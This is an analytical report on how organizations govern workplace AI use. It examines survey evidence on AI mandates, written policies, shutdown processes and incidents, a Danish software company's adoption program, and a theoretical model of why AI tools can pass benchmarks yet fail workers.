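OpenAI says it can stop a research job within 35 seconds, but many organizations that only use AI could not give such a figure. According to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 56 percent of the more than 3,400 people polled in IT auditing, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident. ISACA, a professional association for these fields, sells AI courses and credentials, so it benefits when people feel unprepared.

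Most of the large surveys have sponsors with a similar interest. The numbers may still be right, but the sponsors choose the questions and the respondents. They have asked a lot about written policies, less about whether controls work, and very little about whether employers require AI use.

### The claim that 58 percent of companies require AI use

The best-known figure on mandates comes from a September 2025 poll of 1,295 companies by AI Resume Builder, a vendor that gains publicity from striking numbers about work. IT Brew's *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI* reports that 58 percent "require a certain number of employees to use AI tools". The headline omits "a certain number", wording under which a company of 1,000 people that requires only its ten-person marketing team to use AI would count the same as one that requires everybody to. The figure also doesn't distinguish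 a quota backed by a fine from a line in a training manual, and IT Brew does not say who answered for each company.

The consulting firm McKinsey asked more narrowly whether employees' use of AI is a factor in performance management. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June. They compare the answers of 92 "high performers" with those of everyone else, but give no overall percentage. High performers are respondents who credit AI with significant value and at least 5 percent of their organization's operating profit. The report also lists counting AI use in performance management among "best practices", which fits McKinsey's commercial interest in advising companies on adopting AI.

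Some large employers, including Shopify, Meta and Accenture, have issued AI adoption mandates, but the share of organizations with one is unknown.

### Written policies and named owners

McKinsey asked about controls in a separate survey of about 500 organizations in December 2025 and January 2026, which did not cover China. The respondents worked on AI governance, risk management or AI investment, according to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI published more results from the survey in its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The two reports agree because they use the same answers, so they are not independent evidence.

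Eleven percent of these respondents said their organization had no policies on responsible AI, down from 24 percent a year earlier. Five percent said that no part of the organization had primary responsibility for AI governance, down from 9 percent. A larger share of ISACA's respondents, 25 percent, reported no active AI policy.

Much of this difference probably comes from who answered. McKinsey surveyed people who work on AI governance or investment, so it left out organizations where nobody does this work. Organizations that employ such people are more likely to have a policy and an owner.

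The same problem affects IAPP and Credo AI's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, in which 77 percent of organizations were "currently working on AI governance". IAPP is an association for privacy professionals, and Credo AI sells AI governance software. More than 670 people in 45 countries answered in spring 2024, before most of the mandates this report covers. "Working on" could also describe a company that has just started drafting its first policy. IAPP sent its next governance survey to its own members, according to its *Organizational Digital Governance Report*, so that sample also leaves out many organizations with no one in charge.

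McKinsey found that organizations with a clear owner for responsible AI tend to have more mature practices. On its maturity scale of 1 to 4, organizations that gave responsibility to AI governance specialists or to internal audit and ethics teams averaged 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those with no clear owner. This is partly circular, because governance is one of the five areas scored, and naming an owner may raise the score directly. Companies with more money or more cautious leaders might also be more likely both to name an owner and to score well.

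### From a policy to a working control

Nearly nine in ten organizations in McKinsey's survey had an AI policy, but a policy needs working controls to change what happens in practice. Only about 30 percent had all the necessary practices in place (level 3) for strategy, governance or the control of AI agents.

The ISACA poll shows a similar drop. The table combines figures from the poll's announcement with the share requiring human approval, from BriefGlance's *AI Security Lags*, and the share with a tested shutdown process, from ISACA's *The AI security gap*.

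| What respondents said about their organization | Share |
|---|---|
| They believe employees use AI | 90% |
| It has at least a limited AI policy | 68% |
| It has a formal, comprehensive AI policy | 38% |
| It requires human approval for most AI-generated actions | 36% |
| It has a documented process for shutting down AI systems and tests it regularly | 12% |

At most 32 percent of the organizations with a comprehensive policy have a tested way to switch their systems off (12 ÷ 38), and the share is that high only if every organization in the last row also has such a policy.

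The true share with a tested process may be higher than 12 percent, because 39 percent of respondents did not know whether their organization had a documented process. A privacy lawyer, for example, may never have asked the engineers about one. Still, a shutdown process is less useful if the organization's auditors and security staff do not know about it, since they may be the ones who notice the problem.

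Neither McKinsey's trust survey nor ISACA's announcement gives the share of organizations that test an AI system before people rely on it. The closest figure is that 71 percent of McKinsey's respondents were actively mitigating the risk of inaccuracy, compared with 74 percent who considered it relevant. But "mitigating" can mean asking a chatbot hundreds of questions before launch or just putting a warning below the chat window. New York City, for example, could have reported that it was mitigating inaccuracy the whole time its business chatbot was online.

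The gap is wider for AI that acts on its own. Forty-four percent of respondents considered unintended actions by AI systems a relevant risk, but only 29 percent were working to mitigate it. Meanwhile, companies are using more agents. McKinsey (2025) found that in mid-2025, no more than 10 percent of respondents said their organization was scaling agents in any single business function. Tinkoff and colleagues found that a year later, 40 percent of respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue reported scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27 percent.

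Fear of delay does not seem to explain the missing controls. In McKinsey's trust survey, 16 percent of respondents said responsible-AI policies had slowed product launches, and 19 percent said the policies had sped them up. Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm* reports another survey, in which 46 percent of business leaders said AI underperforms because controls and compliance are not working, yet only 11 percent said organizations should focus primarily on risk and compliance. The 46 percent may mean that controls are too weak or too cumbersome, and these problems would need very different remedies.

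Surveys of this kind cannot detect when an existing control fails. Sullivan & Cromwell, for example, would have scored well on training, written rules and second review before it filed false citations.

### How many organizations report harm

In McKinsey's trust survey, 8 percent of organizations reported an AI incident in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent, but the groups are small. The earlier round had more than 750 respondents, according to McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, and the later one had about 500. Eight percent of those totals is roughly 60 and 40 organizations, so the number with three to five incidents went from about 18 to about 20.

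The decline in confidence is more likely to be real. The share of affected organizations that called their response "excellent" or "good" fell 25 percentage points, from 67 to 42 percent. With groups this small, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 19 points. The mix of organizations also changed between the rounds, which could account for some of the drop.

The survey defines an incident fairly strictly, as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal obligations, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A near miss would not count, and it is unclear whether a chatbot's wrong answer that cost a customer a few hundred dollars would. Respondents can also report only the incidents they know about. The Department of Veterans Affairs had no category for AI in its medical error reporting system, and an organization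 like that could honestly report no incidents. A company that starts looking properly may report more incidents even as it becomes safer.

A quarter of respondents said their policies had reduced the number of incidents, up from 17 percent a year earlier, but the share of organizations with any incident had not changed, and affected organizations reported more of them. Some organizations may have improved while others got worse. Some respondents may also have credited a new policy for a year in which nothing would have gone wrong anyway.

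The public AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, which Stanford HAI describes as a sharp increase. But these include cases in which criminals used deepfakes of a Chinese actor to deceive fans and scammers used AI to copy a bankrupt retailer's website. An employer's internal controls could not have prevented either, so the increase does not show that corporate governance is getting worse.

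### Pressure without a mandate at a Danish software company

Surveys of leaders show little about how staff respond to pressure. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people at a 1,200-employee Danish software company they call SoftHouse. The company makes software for public health, government administration and taxation, where a fault can have legal or safety consequences.

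SoftHouse began its AI program in January 2025. It encouraged employees to experiment with AI but did not require them to use it. Still, it expected half of its software engineers to adopt the tools, and a year later fewer than half had done so. It also asked staff to rate themselves on a five-level scale from novice to heavy use of agents. Managers described people moving up the scale as a sign of success, but some employees felt that managers were pushing them to move up, and one test manager believed colleagues were "motivated to use AI by fear".

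The researchers identified five psychological costs and counted how many people in each role mentioned them.

| Psychological cost | Software engineers (10) | Testers (3) | Architects (3) | Senior managers (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety about being accountable for AI output | 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| More mental effort, largely from checking | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Distress about an uncertain future | 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
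| Loss of identity as a skilled maker of software | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Less meaning and satisfaction in the work | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who mentioned a cost once counts as much as someone who discussed it at length, and most of the groups are very small. Participants volunteered through the director of the AI program, who knew their identities and was also interviewed. That could have discouraged criticism, which makes the engineers' unanimity more striking. But satisfied engineers may have been less interested in taking part.

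The engineers' accounts don't suggest that pressure reduced checking. One engineer read AI output "line by line" because they were accountable for it, and another said the work would go much faster if engineers were not responsible for the code. These accounts fit the two-task model less well than Huang and colleagues' model, in which workers check when they have enough to lose from an error. SoftHouse's engineers remained responsible for mistakes, and its customers and auditors had always demanded careful work. But the study covers only one period, and people who find checking exhausting may not keep it up.

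Raising problems with the company worked in some cases but not others. SoftHouse first gave its staff GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, but dropped it after three months when engineers complained about the quality of the code it produced. Some employees, however, kept their experiments to themselves because they feared colleagues' judgment or were unsure whether the rules allowed what they had done. The company was still writing its full AI policy a year into the program. One engineer said people had discussed some of the study's findings in corridors and at lunch but "never openly confronted them".

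A written policy would have helped here even if it added no new test or approval step, because employees who know what the rules allow can report a failed experiment without worrying that they are admitting to a violation.

### Why executives and staff disagree about the same tool

Tinkoff and colleagues found that eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, with little difference between leaders and staff. But 47 percent of middle managers and staff without management duties reported at least one form of strain, such as stress, mental fatigue or pressure to take on more work, compared with 31 percent of executives and senior managers.

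The survey's overall figures mostly reflect the views of leaders. Of the 1,490 people who described their own use of AI, 1,078 (72 percent) were executives or senior managers.

Leaders and staff often use the same tool for different work. An executive can tolerate a small mistake in a summary of a long report, but an engineer can't tolerate one in code released to a tax agency. At SoftHouse, one architect was delighted to have "a developer in my back pocket" for building prototypes, while a tester had found no use that made testing more efficient, and both could be describing the tool accurately.

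AI can also save time for some people while adding work for others. Suppose four analysts each save three hours a week by drafting with AI, and the colleague who reviews their drafts needs five extra hours to find the errors. The executive's dashboard correctly shows that the team saves seven hours a week overall, even though the reviewer's job now takes longer.

People may also disagree about what to count when judging AI's value. Cha, Wieczorek and Wong (2026), in *The Values of Value in AI Adoption*, held workshops with 15 software interface designers in the United States, Canada and South Korea. The designers considered efficiency, but also whether AI would erode their skills, who would be responsible for the result and how rigorous the work would be. Because the group was small and discussed hypothetical situations, including orders from superiors to use AI, the study shows how designers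 reason but doesn't measure how often mandates cause conflict.

### How a tool can pass a benchmark and fail at work

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) explains how executives and staff can reach different conclusions even when everyone does similar work and cares only about accuracy. The model treats possible tasks as points along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the right answer at some points and estimates the answers between them. Its estimates are good near those points and worse in the middle of a long gap between them, and the user can't see where the gaps are.

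The model uses five symbols:

- **λ** (lambda) is the number of known points per unit of length. A better AI system has a higher λ.
- **X** is the length of a gap between neighboring known points. Its average is 1/λ.
- **σ²(x)** is the expected squared error on task x. Averaged over a gap of length X, it equals X/6.
- **q** is the largest expected squared error at which using the AI is still worthwhile. It is low when mistakes are expensive or hard to check.
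- **R** is a measure of reliability relative to the stakes, equal to 3λq.

The benefit of using the AI on task x, compared with not using it, is

U(x) = 1 − σ²(x)/q

Suppose the gaps alternate between 2 and 8 units long, and q is 1, so the user can tolerate an average gap of up to 6. An evaluator who counts each gap once gets an average length of (2 + 8)/2 = 5. The error is 5/6, or 0.83, so the tool passes.

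A worker's tasks, however, are spread along the whole line. Because the long gaps cover more of the line, 80 percent of the tasks fall in them and 20 percent fall in the short ones. The average gap the worker meets is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8. The error is 6.8/6, or 1.13, so the tool fails. The evaluator and the worker both calculated correctly but averaged over different things, which statisticians call the inspection paradox.

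If the known points are scattered at random, the difference is larger. The average error that workers encounter is 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) calculated from the average gap. Using the tool for everything is worthwhile only if R is at least 1. With the same average gap of 5, λ is 0.2 and R is 0.6, well below that threshold.

Gans applies this result to workplaces that tell people to use AI by default. In the example with alternating gaps, a worker who uses the tool for every task loses 0.13 per task on average (1 − 1.13). A worker who has learned to recognize the short gaps and uses the tool only there gains 0.2 × (1 − 2/6), which is also 0.13. A mandate to use the tool for every task would turn that gain into a loss, with no change in the tool or the worker's skill.

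The model is theoretical, and Gans does not estimate λ or q for any real system. The result also depends on how the organization builds its benchmark. If an evaluator drew test questions at random from employees' work, the benchmark would include the long gaps in the right proportion, and the paradox would disappear. Better AI also helps. Doubling λ in the example shrinks the gaps to 1 and 4 and lowers the average gap that workers encounter to 3.4, well within the limit. But 80 percent of their tasks still fall in the longer gaps, so workers may keep encountering surprising failures after the benchmark score improves.

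### Whether mandates reduce verification

None of these surveys tests whether mandates lead people to check AI output less. Tinkoff and colleagues came closest. They asked whether AI use counts in performance management and whether the organization has decided when a person must check a model's output. But they report the two answers separately, so we can't tell whether organizations that reward AI use are more or less likely to have rules for human review. Having a rule also would not show that anyone follows it.

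Many organizations could have both a mandate and weak controls even if the two were unrelated. Suppose 58 percent of organizations really did require AI use and 64 percent did not require human approval for most AI-generated actions. By chance alone, 37 percent would have both (0.58 × 0.64). Only a noticeably higher figure would suggest a connection, and it could still have another cause, such as leaders who care little about risk.

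The study of the medical-device company's quota allowed a causal comparison but did not measure whether employees checked AI outputs either. A better survey would cover employees instead of their leaders. Researchers could ask them whether a manager counts their AI use and, of the last ten AI outputs they relied on, how many they had checked first. They would then compare people who do similar work in the same company, before and after a target for AI use takes effect. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so researchers should also test them with planted errors, as a law firm could do with false citations.
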